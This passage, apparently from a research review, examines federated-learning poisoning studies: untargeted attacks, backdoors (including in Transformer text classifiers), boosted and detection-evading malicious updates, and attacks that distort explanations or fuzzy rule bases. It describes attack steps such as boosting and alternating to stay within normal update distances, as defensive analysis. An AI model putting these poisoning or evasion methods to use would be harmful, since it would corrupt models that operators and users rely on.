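| 0.1%, poisoned data | average | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| 0.01%, poisoned updates | average | 3.7 to 10.0 |
| 0.1%, poisoned data, or 0.01%, poisoned updates | norm bounding, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | at most 1 |
| 0.1%, poisoned updates over 5,000 rounds | Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | none |
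| 0.1%, poisoned updates over 5,000 rounds | norm bounding | less than 5 |
| 1%, either kind | norm bounding, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | less than 1 in most settings |

(The figures for the average come from the paper's introduction. For FEMNIST it gives losses of 2.0 points from poisoned data and 10.0 from poisoned updates, but the results section gives about 5 and about 2.)

When 10% of clients were malicious, the attacks did reduce accuracy. On FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding, although 10% is well within the share of malicious clients that its theory covers. Norm bounding also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, but the server needs the length of each update, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

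Some robust aggregation rules reduce accuracy more than the attacks they are meant to stop. With 1,000 honest clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum was thus about 40 points less accurate than plain averaging with no attacker present, while poisoned updates from 0.01% of the clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 3.7 points on the same task.

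### Why the plain average seemed robust

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that phone federations are highly robust even with plain averaging, but this conclusion is less well supported than the one about norm bounding. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall in accuracy on FEMNIST from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system. The loss of 9 or 10 points caused by one malicious client in 10,000 is larger.

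The result also depends on the small number of clients drawn per round. Under plain averaging, a single enormous update stopped all further learning in these experiments. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients are drawn per round, each round has a 0.5% chance of including a malicious one, so the model trains for about 200 rounds on average before this happens. The paper notes that production systems may draw up to 5,000 clients per round, which raises the chance to 39% and shortens the average wait to two or three rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that drawing more clients strengthened this attack, but they did not test it at that scale.

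They compared the highest accuracy each model reached in any round, so a collapse later in training does not count. This measure is reasonable if the operator notices the collapse and returns to an earlier version of the model. It is less suitable for Tolpegin and colleagues' attack, where the harm varied with which clients were drawn in each round and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The evidence on poisoned data is more consistent. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging lost negligible accuracy even with 10% malicious clients, when each of those clients held a realistic amount of data. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, 10% malicious clients also lowered overall accuracy by only a fraction of a point. The serious loss was confined to one class, and Shejwalkar and colleagues did not set out to measure losses in individual classes.

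### How many clients an attacker can control

The two papers that argue most explicitly for realistic assumptions chose quite different ones.

| Assumption | Earlier untargeted studies, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues (phones) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | thousands to billions; 1,000 to 34,000 in the experiments | 100 |
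| Clients per round | all | a small fraction | 10 |
| Malicious clients | 20% to 50% | up to 0.1% with poisoned data, 0.01% with poisoned updates | 1% to 10% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on cost. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap phone, that would cost more than $6 billion. Controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app changes. They argue that people with such a network of phones could make money more easily from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. Someone inside the company could control a larger share of the clients, but would probably also have access to the server and so would not need to pose as a client.

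This argument depends on the operator being able to keep out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. That is sensible advice, but some operators may not have followed it. Even with such checks, content farms would get through because they use genuine phones.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) say that differing assumptions about attackers have left the field confused. They propose an intermediate case in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to craft stronger attacks. The attacker would then need to break into fewer devices.

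Other researchers have looked for attacks that work under the stricter conditions. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts Shejwalkar and colleagues' production parameters for an attack based on catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it has learned when it trains on other examples. Researchers also still disagree about label flipping. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) lists it among the most widely discussed attacks but cites work showing that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until they have little effect.

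When the clients are institutions, the dispute is less about the share of malicious clients, because one of six hospitals is already 17% of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions and found that poisoned data had no effect under plain averaging, even when all the malicious users belonged to a few institutions. They did not test poisoned updates, because they consider it unlikely that anyone could break into a bank or hospital and stay there throughout training, or that the institution would risk a breach of contract. These reasons concern the motive for an attack and its difficulty, so they do not apply to accidents such as a software fault, which can distort a hospital's updates for weeks.

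### Backdoors with random selection

A backdoor may need fewer malicious clients than an untargeted attack, because honest clients' training does little to correct it. Suppose a model computes the score wx + vt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Honest data never contain the trigger, so honest training leaves v unchanged. If a malicious client with a tenth of the weight in the average returns v = 10 whenever it takes part, v rises from 0 to 1.0 after one such round, 1.9 after two and 6.5 after ten. In a neural network, the trigger shares weights with the ordinary task, so honest training can remove the backdoor, but this may take many rounds.

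Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors differ from untargeted attacks. They cite work in which simple label flipping planted a backdoor despite advanced defences, whereas label flipping had hardly any effect as an untargeted attack, even on an unprotected federation. They also cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose backdoor in a next-word model succeeded more than 90% of the time under plain averaging, and Bhagoji and colleagues, who needed only one malicious client to get a chosen example misclassified. The reassuring results on untargeted attacks therefore do not extend to backdoors.

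To test whether backdoors survive more realistic conditions, Chen and colleagues ran six attacks in an ideal federation, where clients had similar data and reliable devices, and again in one where data, computing power and connections varied. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random and took a plain average of their updates. The malicious clients did not enlarge theirs.

In the ideal federation several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under practical conditions the results varied much more:

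- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack (EdgeCase) stayed effective, while three others had much lower success rates at every malicious share.
- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, an attack called DBA reached a high success rate at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often.

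More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Because the data, devices and connections changed together, the comparison does not show which of them weakened the attacks. The published version also leaves out the results for untargeted attacks.

The text results are probably the most worrying, because the stronger attacks often succeeded while reducing ordinary accuracy only slightly. The two tasks were classifying film reviews and classifying news articles, and the models were Transformers, the type of network also used in large language models. It is uncertain how far these results apply to federated fine-tuning of language models that write text, where a backdoor could change whole answers instead of a single label.

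Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues say that non-IID data make poisoning more dangerous, which appears to conflict with these findings. Both may be right, because non-IID data weaken robust aggregation rules, and Chen and colleagues didn't use one. Without such a rule, non-IID data may only make the attack less predictable. Chen and colleagues' choice of a plain average is realistic, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed offered a robust rule.

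Some of their arguments about client selection overstate the attacker's difficulty. They calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a chance of only 0.001% when the server draws 10% of the clients, but this is the chance that one particular client is drawn all five times. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this in five consecutive rounds is about 13%. Their argument is stronger for attacks that need a large group in the same round. To have at least four malicious clients among the ten drawn in 99% of rounds, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100.

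### Attackers without coordination or access to other updates

Many poisoning experiments let malicious clients share information. Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed them to exchange data and updates, and Chen and colleagues allowed them to see each other's past updates. *XFED* (2026) describes itself as the first investigation of model poisoning without collusion. Each infected device creates its malicious update alone, as independent copies of the same malware might. According to the paper, infecting real devices with malware is a more realistic way to reach a significant share of clients than creating fake clients.

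Malicious clients can push the model in roughly the same direction without communicating, because they all start from the same global model and each may reverse what it learns from similar data. If they instead push in different directions, their lack of coordination should weaken the attack, because their updates partly cancel, as independent errors do.

An attacker may also want to cancel one honest client's contribution. If the honest client sends u and both have equal weight, an update of −u removes that contribution from the sum. This could reduce accuracy on a class that only the honest client has, with less effect on the other classes. To cancel the contribution exactly, the attacker must know u before sending its own update. Chen and colleagues reject attacks that need honest clients' current updates, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss the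 deadline. An attacker can cancel the contribution approximately without knowing u by training on similar examples with the wrong labels, which works against the honest client's training on that class, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping.

### Ranking clients on more than accuracy

If a server scores clients only by what they add to accuracy, it may overlook their effects on other properties of the model. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored simulated clients on four properties:

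- accuracy;
- fairness, which is higher the more equally often the model gives a certain output to two groups, such as men and women;
- reliability, the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise disturbs the input;
- resilience, the share of correct predictions that survive a small change to the input designed to cause an error.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, film reviews and census data, with 4 or 20 clients and five repetitions. None of the clients was faulty or malicious. Pejo scored each client with an approximate Shapley value and by leaving it out and measuring the change. He compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

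The accuracy ranking did not agree with the other three. With 20 clients and Shapley scores, all 16 correlations between accuracy and another property lay between −0.08 and 0.08. With 4 clients they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, and 11 of the 16 were above 0.1 or below −0.1. But correlations between rankings of four clients vary a lot by chance. If these figures are averages over the five repetitions, correlations between unrelated rankings would typically differ from zero by about 0.26. The reliability and resilience rankings agreed with each other, with correlations above 0.5 for the four clients with non-IID data.

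The leave-one-out scores do not fully support Pejo's conclusion that reliability and resilience are largely independent of accuracy. For 20 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the correlation with accuracy was −0.37 for reliability and −0.55 for resilience, so clients that improved accuracy tended to make the model easier to disturb. These negative correlations may reflect how the model changed during training. After one round, the CIFAR-10 model was inaccurate but stable, with reliability and resilience around 0.9. As accuracy rose, both fell to between about 0.05 and 0.3. A client that taught the model more would therefore raise accuracy but lower reliability and resilience.

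A poisoned model can be useless and still score perfectly on fairness, reliability and resilience. If an attack makes the model give the same answer to every input, noise never changes a prediction, no altered input turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and both groups receive that answer equally often. A server that rewarded clients for these qualities without also checking accuracy could reward the attacker.

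## Experiments on explanations when the attack targets predictions

An attack on a model's predictions may also change the explanations of those predictions, even if the attacker does not intend this. Few experiments have measured this side effect. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, and only one measured how federated learning affects explanations. That study, by Fiosina, was about honest clients. It applied six attribution methods to models that predict taxi journey times in the Brunswick region. The clients' local models ranked the input features differently, but the combined attributions stayed consistent with those of a centrally trained model.

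The reviewers warn that there are too few measurements to conclude that there is no effect. Only nine of the 37 studies used a real federation, and the reviewers did not record which aggregation rule each one used. Later experiments show that federated training with only honest clients can change explanations considerably, so a study of poisoning has to separate the attacker's effect from the effect of the training itself.

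### Grad-CAM maps after honest training

In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) trained a network to detect deepfakes, which are synthetic or manipulated videos of faces. Their data came from 1,000 real videos and 5,000 fake ones made with five methods. They trained one model centrally and four others with FedAvg across five simulated honest clients.

The researchers varied how much the clients' data differed by using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide each class among clients in random shares. The smaller its parameter α, the more uneven the shares. At α = 0.1, one client usually gets most of a class. They call α = 1 nearly IID, but even then the client with the largest share of a class gets 46% of it on average, compared with 20% if the shares were equal.

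The table shows the results on 12,037 test images. AOPC is the deletion score for faithfulness, and the overlap compares the top 20% of pixels in each map with the top 20% in the central model's map.

| Training | Accuracy | AOPC | Overlap with central maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.7% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.108 | 0.55 |
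| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.049 | 0.53 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4% | −0.010 | 0.13 |

The explanations were more faithful than the central model's at α = 1.0 and 0.5, as measured by AOPC. Shahid and Mehboob conclude that faithfulness matched the central model's at α = 0.3, but it was significantly lower in their own test, though only by 0.07 standard deviations. The difference disappeared at α = 0.1.

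An overlap of 0.51 to 0.55 means about 70% of the highlighted pixels were the same in both maps. The remaining difference could reflect a large effect of federated training or none at all, because the study did not compare two central models trained from different seeds. The overlap of 0.13 at α = 0.1 is easier to interpret because it is close to the 0.11 expected from two random selections of 20% of the pixels.

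Shahid and Mehboob describe the explanations at α = 0.1 as actively misleading, because deleting the highlighted pixels slightly raised the model's confidence on average. A simpler reading is that the model hardly responded to the pictures, so no map could have identified pixels that mattered much to it. Its AOPC scores varied far less between images than those of the other models (a standard deviation of 0.06 against about 0.3), even though the last deletion step blanks the whole picture. If the test images have the same mix of real and fake as the videos, a model that called every image fake would have been right about 83% of the time, more often than this one.

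The higher scores at α = 1.0 and 0.5 are also uncertain. The study measured confidence in "fake" for every image, including real ones, where that confidence should already be near zero and deleting pixels can hardly lower it. Each score also depends on how the model classifies a blank image. If the model classifies a blank image as real, its confidence in "fake" will fall on fake images whichever pixels are deleted first, which raises its AOPC. Deleting random pixels from the same images would have shown how much of the score came from this effect.

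The evidence for a relationship between α and faithfulness is weaker than the paper's p-value of less than 0.001 implies. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking in either direction has a 1 in 12 probability of occurring by chance. The paper does not report repeated training runs, and testing thousands of images on one model does not show how much a second run would differ.

### SHAP rankings at clients with different data

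Rumesh, Senevirathna and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Analysis over Centralized and Federated Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Networks*, compared SHAP values from central and federated models that detect attacks in network traffic. They used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD, and ten simulated clients. The share of attack traffic varied across clients from 20% to 90% in UNSW-NB15 and from 20% to 70% in NSL-KDD. They averaged the SHAP values over 100 random divisions of the data.

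The federated model was less accurate than the central one on both datasets (89.7% against 93.8%, and 96.5% against 99.0%). The clients' explanations ranked the features differently from the central model's, and the difference grew with the share of attack traffic at the client. The most important feature was often the same, though less often on UNSW-NB15 than on NSL-KDD.

These differences may come mostly from the background data, on which SHAP scores depend, rather than from how the models were trained. Rumesh and colleagues used the entire training set as background data for the central model but only the client's own data for the federated one. The clients seem to have used the same global model, since each detected 99.4% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. If so, the variation between their rankings must come from their data.

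This effect can be large even in a linear model. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is w(x − μ), where w is the feature's weight, x its value and μ its mean in the background data. Suppose w is 1 and x is 10 for a given connection. If the mean is 4 in the full dataset and 7 at the client, the SHAP value is 6 with the full dataset as background and 3 with the client's data, although the model and the connection are the same.

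The average size of the scores also depends on how much the feature varies. If its spread is 20% larger at a client and the shape of the distribution is the same, its average absolute score will also be 20% larger. Rumesh and colleagues found such a linear relationship for the top-ranked features at clients with the most attack traffic. The more a feature's standard deviation differed from that in the central data, the more its SHAP value differed too. To isolate the effect of federated training, they would have had to explain both models with the same background data and test cases.

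Clients can also train their models to explain predictions more consistently. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* proposes a method in which each client sends the server a short list of the most important features for each class. The server combines the lists into a common reference, and the clients' training then gently favours explanations that agree with it. On both IID and non-IID data, the paper reports the same accuracy as FedAvg, better deletion scores and smaller differences between clients' explanations, which means that some of the variation between honest clients' explanations is avoidable.

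### A boosted update that changes one prediction

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, made an early comparison of explanations from clean and poisoned federated models. Their attacker controls one of ten clients and wants the global model to misclassify one chosen picture while remaining accurate on everything else. In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to classify an unaltered Fashion-MNIST picture of a sandal as a sneaker. All ten clients have similar data and take part in every round.

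The attack works as follows.

1. The malicious client starts from the current global model and trains it for a few steps to call the sandal a sneaker. This gives an update v.
2. It multiplies v by ten and sends 10v to the server.
3. The server gives each client a weight of one tenth, so the attacker's contribution to the average is v, at full strength.

The multiplication, called boosting, keeps averaging from diluting the attacker's update. Suppose the attacker wants to raise one weight by 0.5, while each of the nine honest clients raises it by 0.1. Without boosting, the average rises by 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. With boosting, it rises by 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59. The honest updates still count, so the model continues to learn its ordinary task.

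After three rounds, the global model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and its overall accuracy still converged to a good level. The attack failed completely when the malicious client relied only on mislabelled data, adding 1,000 copies of the sandal with the wrong label to the thousands of pictures already in its training data. Boosting the update from this data harmed the global model's accuracy, because it enlarged everything the client had learned.

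On US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the simple boosted attack also changed the chosen prediction, but it lowered overall accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%.

### Hiding the boosted update

A server that tested the client's model separately would easily detect the simple attack, because without the honest updates the malicious model's accuracy was never within 10 percentage points of the global model's. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore designed a version that alternates between pursuing the attack and avoiding detection. The client trains briefly on the sandal and boosts only that change. It then takes ten steps that improve accuracy on its ordinary data and keep its update close to the average honest update from the previous round. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as the global one, and the distance between its update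 and the honest updates was within the normal range.

The attacker can also predict how the honest clients will change the model by assuming they will repeat their combined update from the previous round. It then starts its own training from the predicted model. The table shows the global model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker.

| Round | Simple attack | Simple, with prediction | Alternating attack | Alternating, with prediction |
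|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Hiding the update slowed the attack by a round or two, and the prediction made up for most of the delay. On the census data, the alternating attack kept overall accuracy at 84% while the global model gave the answer the attacker wanted with a confidence of about 0.7.

Robust aggregation did not reliably prevent these attacks, although one bad client in ten is well within what Krum and the median tolerate. A model can satisfy the theoretical guarantees for these rules and still misclassify one picture. Krum selected the alternating attack's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and a boosting factor of two was enough because Krum does not average the update with others. Krum selected the simple attack's update in 34 rounds, but that attack ruined the model's overall accuracy. Against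 the median, the simple attack worked without boosting and reached a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, while the alternating attack failed.

### What looking at the explanations can establish

Bhagoji and colleagues then compared explanations of the clean and the poisoned model for one randomly chosen target picture. They used several attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, and judged the maps "nearly visually indistinguishable". The maps for pictures the attack was not meant to affect also looked much the same. The researchers concluded that explanation methods are fragile.

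The comparison shows that a poisoned model's maps can look normal even for the picture it misclassifies, so an auditor can't rely on a suspicious map to reveal this attack. It doesn't show how often this happens. If the maps looked visibly different for 95% of target pictures, a single random choice would produce a similar pair 5% of the time. To put the share of visibly different maps below 5% with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed 59 random targets, with the two models' maps looking alike for every one. They also gave no similarity score such as SSIM, and did not report testing whether people who didn't know which model was poisoned could tell the maps apart.

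A good reason to measure Integrated Gradients maps instead of only looking at them is that their scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Suppose both maps explain the class "sneaker", and both models give that class a probability near zero for the baseline. The clean model's scores for the sandal then add up to almost zero, while the poisoned model's add up to almost one. The maps can still look identical, because software often divides each map by its maximum before displaying it. For example, scores of (0.01, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) on three pixels both become (0.5, 1, 0.5).

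If each map instead explains its own model's answer, one shows the evidence for "sandal" and the other the evidence for "sneaker". Both models may well use the outline of the shoe but label it differently. Similar maps would then be faithful, and it would be a mistake to expect a map of important pixels to reveal a wrong label. Fashion-MNIST makes similar maps even more likely, because each picture shows a single item on an empty background and has only 784 pixels.

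Some attribution methods also produce maps that depend more on edges in the picture than on the model. Shahid and Mehboob checked for this by comparing Grad-CAM maps from their trained central model with maps from the same network with random weights. The overlap was below 0.3, the limit they had set in advance. Bhagoji and colleagues report no such check. If a method gives almost the same map for a network with random weights, it will also give almost the same map for a clean model and a poisoned one.

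### Poisoning and faithfulness in intrusion detection

An untargeted attack can lower measured faithfulness as well as accuracy, according to *Auditing Explanation Faithfulness in Privacy-Preserving Federated Intrusion Detection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. The study used two network-traffic datasets, two types of neural network and three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP.

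Its main measure is the gap between two deletion tests, one that removes the highest-scoring features first and one that removes the lowest-scoring features first. If an attribution is faithful, the model's confidence should fall much faster in the first test. For example, average falls of 0.62 and 0.04 give a gap of 0.58. Random scores would give a gap of about zero, since the order of deletion would make no difference. The gap is therefore more informative than a single AOPC score, which can be high simply because a model reacts strongly to any deletion.

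Under FedAvg, a strong model-poisoning attack lowered the model's utility (how well it detected attacks) from 0.83 to 0.20 and its faithfulness gap from 0.58 to 0.21. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum preserved both. Without poisoning, however, the median and Multi-Krum reduced faithfulness somewhat, so the researchers recommend the trimmed mean as the best compromise.

These results are compatible with the similar-looking maps that Bhagoji and colleagues found. Their attacker changed a single prediction and left the rest of the model largely intact, while the attack on the intrusion detector disabled most of the model. Bhagoji and colleagues also compared maps with each other, whereas the intrusion detection study tested the faithfulness of its maps.

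### Less accurate models with higher faithfulness scores

The intrusion-detection study was mainly about differential privacy, a method that limits what a trained model can reveal about any single training example. During training, each client caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. This significantly raised the faithfulness scores of the explanations, which the researchers had expected to fall. It also made the models less accurate, most of all on rare attacks. The F1 score for man-in-the-middle attacks, where someone secretly relays messages between two parties, dropped from 0.65 to 0.05.

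To find out why faithfulness rose, the researchers trained models without differential privacy and held their accuracy down to the same level in three ways. Most of the rise in faithfulness appeared in these models too, so differential privacy had raised the scores mainly by making the models less accurate. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the models' initial confidence.

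A worse model can get a higher score. Suppose an accurate detector recognises an attack from any one of three features. It stays 95% confident until all three are deleted, when its confidence drops to 50%. A weaker detector uses only the first feature, so its confidence drops from 80% to 50% as soon as that feature is deleted.

| Features deleted | Accurate model's fall in confidence | Weaker model's fall in confidence |
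|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The weaker model scores twice as high, even if both attributions correctly identify the features that their models use. The more accurate model scores lower on deletion tests because it can still use other evidence after some features are deleted. This might partly explain the high AOPC at α = 1.0 in the deepfake experiment, where the federated model was slightly less accurate than the central one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy and AOPC fell together among the four federated models.

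This makes clean and poisoned models harder to compare, because a fall in accuracy can raise or lower the faithfulness score. Weakening the model through differential privacy raised the score, while poisoning lowered both accuracy and faithfulness. If the loss of accuracy alone would have raised the score, the attack may have reduced faithfulness by more than the 0.37 points measured. Alternatively, a model that barely works may respond so little to its inputs that no attribution could score well, as in the deepfake experiment at α = 0.1.

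The accuracy-matched models were a control for differential privacy, so they do not settle this question for poisoning. A suitable control would be a clean model with its utility held down to 0.20. If that model also had a gap of about 0.21, the fall would reflect low utility, and there would be no reason to think that poisoning harmed the explanations in any other way.

### Models that consist of readable rules

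Some models need no separate attribution method because people can read how they reach a decision. A fuzzy rule-based classifier, for example, might contain the rule "IF the bitrate is low AND the interruptions are long THEN the video quality is poor". It is called fuzzy because a value can belong partly to two neighboring categories, so a bitrate can be 70% low and 30% medium. The classifier uses the rule with the best combination of fit to the case and reliability, and that rule is also the explanation. The explanation is therefore always faithful to the model, even a poisoned one, but it may differ considerably from a clean model's explanation.

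Daole, Ducange and colleagues, in *Security Threats to Explainable Classifiers in Federated Learning*, tested attacks on such models. Training takes only one round. Each client creates a rule for every example in its data, removes duplicates, and sends each remaining rule with a numerator and a denominator. The denominator is the total fit of all the client's examples to the rule's conditions. The numerator is the part of that total from examples whose label matches the rule's conclusion. The rule's weight is the numerator divided by the denominator.

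The server combines identical rules by adding the numerators and denominators of their weights. If one client sends 8/10 and another 1/5, the combined weight is 9/15 = 0.6. When rules have the same conditions but different conclusions, the server keeps only the one with the highest weight.

This method of resolving conflicts lets a single attacker overrule many honest clients. If ten honest clients agree on a rule with a weight of 0.9, one malicious client can replace it by sending the opposite conclusion with a weight of 1. In the experiments, the malicious clients drew both numbers in the weight's ratio at random between 0 and 100, so about half of their weights exceeded 1, the maximum for an honest client. A server could reject weights above 1, but an attacker could then send 100/100, which gives exactly 1.

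### More rules or wrong conclusions

Daole and colleagues used two datasets, each with two classes. One contains signals from a gamma-ray telescope, divided among 20 clients, and the other contains measurements of video-streaming quality, divided among 30. They ran each attack three times. The table shows the number of rules in the global model when about a third of the clients were malicious.

| Attack | Telescope rules (1,800 without attack) | Streaming rules (4,809 without attack) | Loss in F1 |
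|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the training data | 1,800 | 4,809 | large |
| Random conclusions and weights | 1,800 | 4,809 | large |
| Random weights | 1,800 | 4,809 | moderate |
| Additional examples with random values | 1,981 | 5,175 | little or none |
| Entirely random rules | 3,491 | 8,437 | little or none |

The most harmful attack lowered the F1 score from 0.76 to 0.61 on the telescope data and from 0.74 to 0.55 on the streaming data. Random labels and random conclusions did the most damage. Neither changed the number of rules, because both kept the conditions, which describe situations that really occur, and changed only the predictions attached to them. Checking the model's size alone would therefore not have revealed these attacks, although many of the model's explanations were now wrong about the world.

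Entirely random rules, by contrast, nearly doubled the size of the model and made it much harder to read, but hardly affected its predictions, because random conditions rarely fit a real case. The telescope data have ten features with five fuzzy categories each, and a value can belong to at most two neighbouring categories. If the attacker picks each category at random, the probability that a rule fits a given case at all is at most (2/5)¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The streaming data have 30 features with three categories each, so the probability is at most (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. An operator who monitored only accuracy would miss this attack. It leaves the explanation of each single prediction almost unchanged, but adds so many useless rules that the useful ones are hard to find.

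Federated training can also enlarge a rule base without any attack. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues describe a fuzzy model for regression that had more rules on average after federated training than after central training, which they regard as a loss of interpretability. A large number of rules is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the server knows how many to expect from honest clients with similar data.

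Daole and colleagues also attacked a small neural network on the same data. It scored slightly higher than the rule-based model without attacks (F1 of 0.78 versus 0.76) and withstood random labels much better. They suggest that averaging dilutes the wrong labels in the neural network, while the rule-based model turns them directly into wrong or conflicting rules. Careless labelling could cause the same damage. The rule-based model is easier to read but was more vulnerable on these datasets. However, the two models also used different aggregation methods, and a rule-based model that resolved conflicts better might do as well as the neural network.

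The researchers describe a backdoor for rule-based models as well, though they did not test it. The attacker adds one rule that gives the answer it wants in a chosen, unusual situation. If no honest client has a rule for that situation, the server accepts the attacker's rule because it conflicts with no other. The rule should have little or no effect on overall accuracy. Unlike a backdoor in a neural network, the rule is written in plain words, so Daole and colleagues propose reading the rules that clients submit to check them. A reviewer would still have to find the false rule among 1,800 or more others and recognise it as false. An honest hospital with rare patients would also submit rules that no other client has.

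## Experiments in which the explanation is the target

An attacker may want to change a model's explanations without changing its predictions. If a doctor or regulator uses the explanations to decide whether to trust the model, such an attack could discredit a sound model or hide the faults of a bad one. A client can alter the explanations in three ways.

| Route | What the client corrupts | When | Does the global model change? |
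|---|---|---|---|
| The model | its training data or its update | during training | yes |
| Shared summaries | the lists of important features that it sends to the server | whenever the server updates its combined list | not necessarily |
| Background data | the examples that an explainer such as SHAP uses to fill in missing features | usually after training | no |

The last column matters because a changed explanation may correctly describe a model that has also changed. If the model is the same as before, only the explanation is wrong.

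### Correct labels, altered colours

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) attack the global model's explanations by altering the data that clients train on. Malicious clients recolour their own training images, keep the correct labels and otherwise follow the agreed procedure. For each image, a client tries various colour changes and discards those that alter the current global model's prediction. Of the remaining changes, it keeps the one that shifts the model's Grad-CAM map the most, and trains on the recoloured image.

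According to the researchers, Grad-CAM highlights an object partly because its colours stand out from the background. The recoloured images weaken that contrast, so a model trained on them presumably has to rely on other features to predict the same label, and averaging carries part of this change into the global model. As in the two-feature example from the theory section, the shift does not increase the loss if the other features predict the label equally well.

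The experiments used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Animals-10 (28,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal) and Fire (about 3,000 outdoor pictures with or without a fire). Malicious clients made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the federation, and the server used FedAvg. The researchers compared the Grad-CAM maps of the clean and poisoned models. The table shows the SSIM and peak overlap (the percentage of the highest-scoring pixels that the two maps share) after 50 rounds.

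| Dataset | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.630 / 66.3% | 0.389 / 41.2% | 0.317 / 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 / 61.2% | 0.403 / 41.4% | 0.408 / 40.7% |
| Animals-10 | 0.633 / 69.8% | 0.423 / 47.5% | 0.350 / 39.6% |
| Fire | 0.651 / 70.9% | 0.429 / 49.8% | 0.351 / 41.3% |

On CIFAR-10, about 98% of predictions stayed the same. The maps had changed less after 20 rounds, when SSIM on CIFAR-10 was 0.745, 0.611 and 0.552 for the three shares. (The paper's abstract describes a fall in peak overlap of up to 35%, but in the results the overlap falls *to* 35.5%, a loss of almost 65 points.)

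Riya and colleagues acknowledge that no universal threshold exists, but suggest that the loss becomes significant when SSIM drops below 0.4 and peak overlap below about 50%. By this standard, the loss was not significant on any dataset with 10% malicious clients. With 30%, it was significant only on CIFAR-10, although the other three datasets came close. A share of 30% is far more than the 0.1% of phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data, but two malicious hospitals in a federation of six would exceed it.

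### No comparison between honest runs

In the results without malicious clients, SSIM is exactly 1 and peak overlap is exactly 100% on every dataset. Two separately trained models would almost never match exactly, so the researchers apparently compared the clean model with itself. They therefore seem to have no baseline comparing two honest runs.

With 10% malicious clients, much of the apparent damage to the explanations could be ordinary variation between models. In Riya and colleagues' experiment, the clean and poisoned models shared between 61% and 71% of their highlighted pixels at that level. In Shahid and Mehboob's deepfake experiment, a centrally trained model and a federated one shared about 70% with no attacker present. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different data, networks and pixel thresholds.

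An effect of the attack is much more plausible at higher shares of malicious clients. SSIM fell with every increase in that share, on every dataset and at both rounds, with one exception (CIFAR-100 after 50 rounds, where it rose from 0.403 to 0.408). Random differences between runs are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

A second honest run would have provided the missing baseline, which can only be guessed from the reported numbers. On CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, the loss of similarity (1 − SSIM) was 0.37 with 10% malicious clients and 0.61 with 30%. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.25 at 0%, which would imply an SSIM of 0.75 between two honest runs. But a curve that starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off fits about equally well, and would imply that the attack caused the whole loss.

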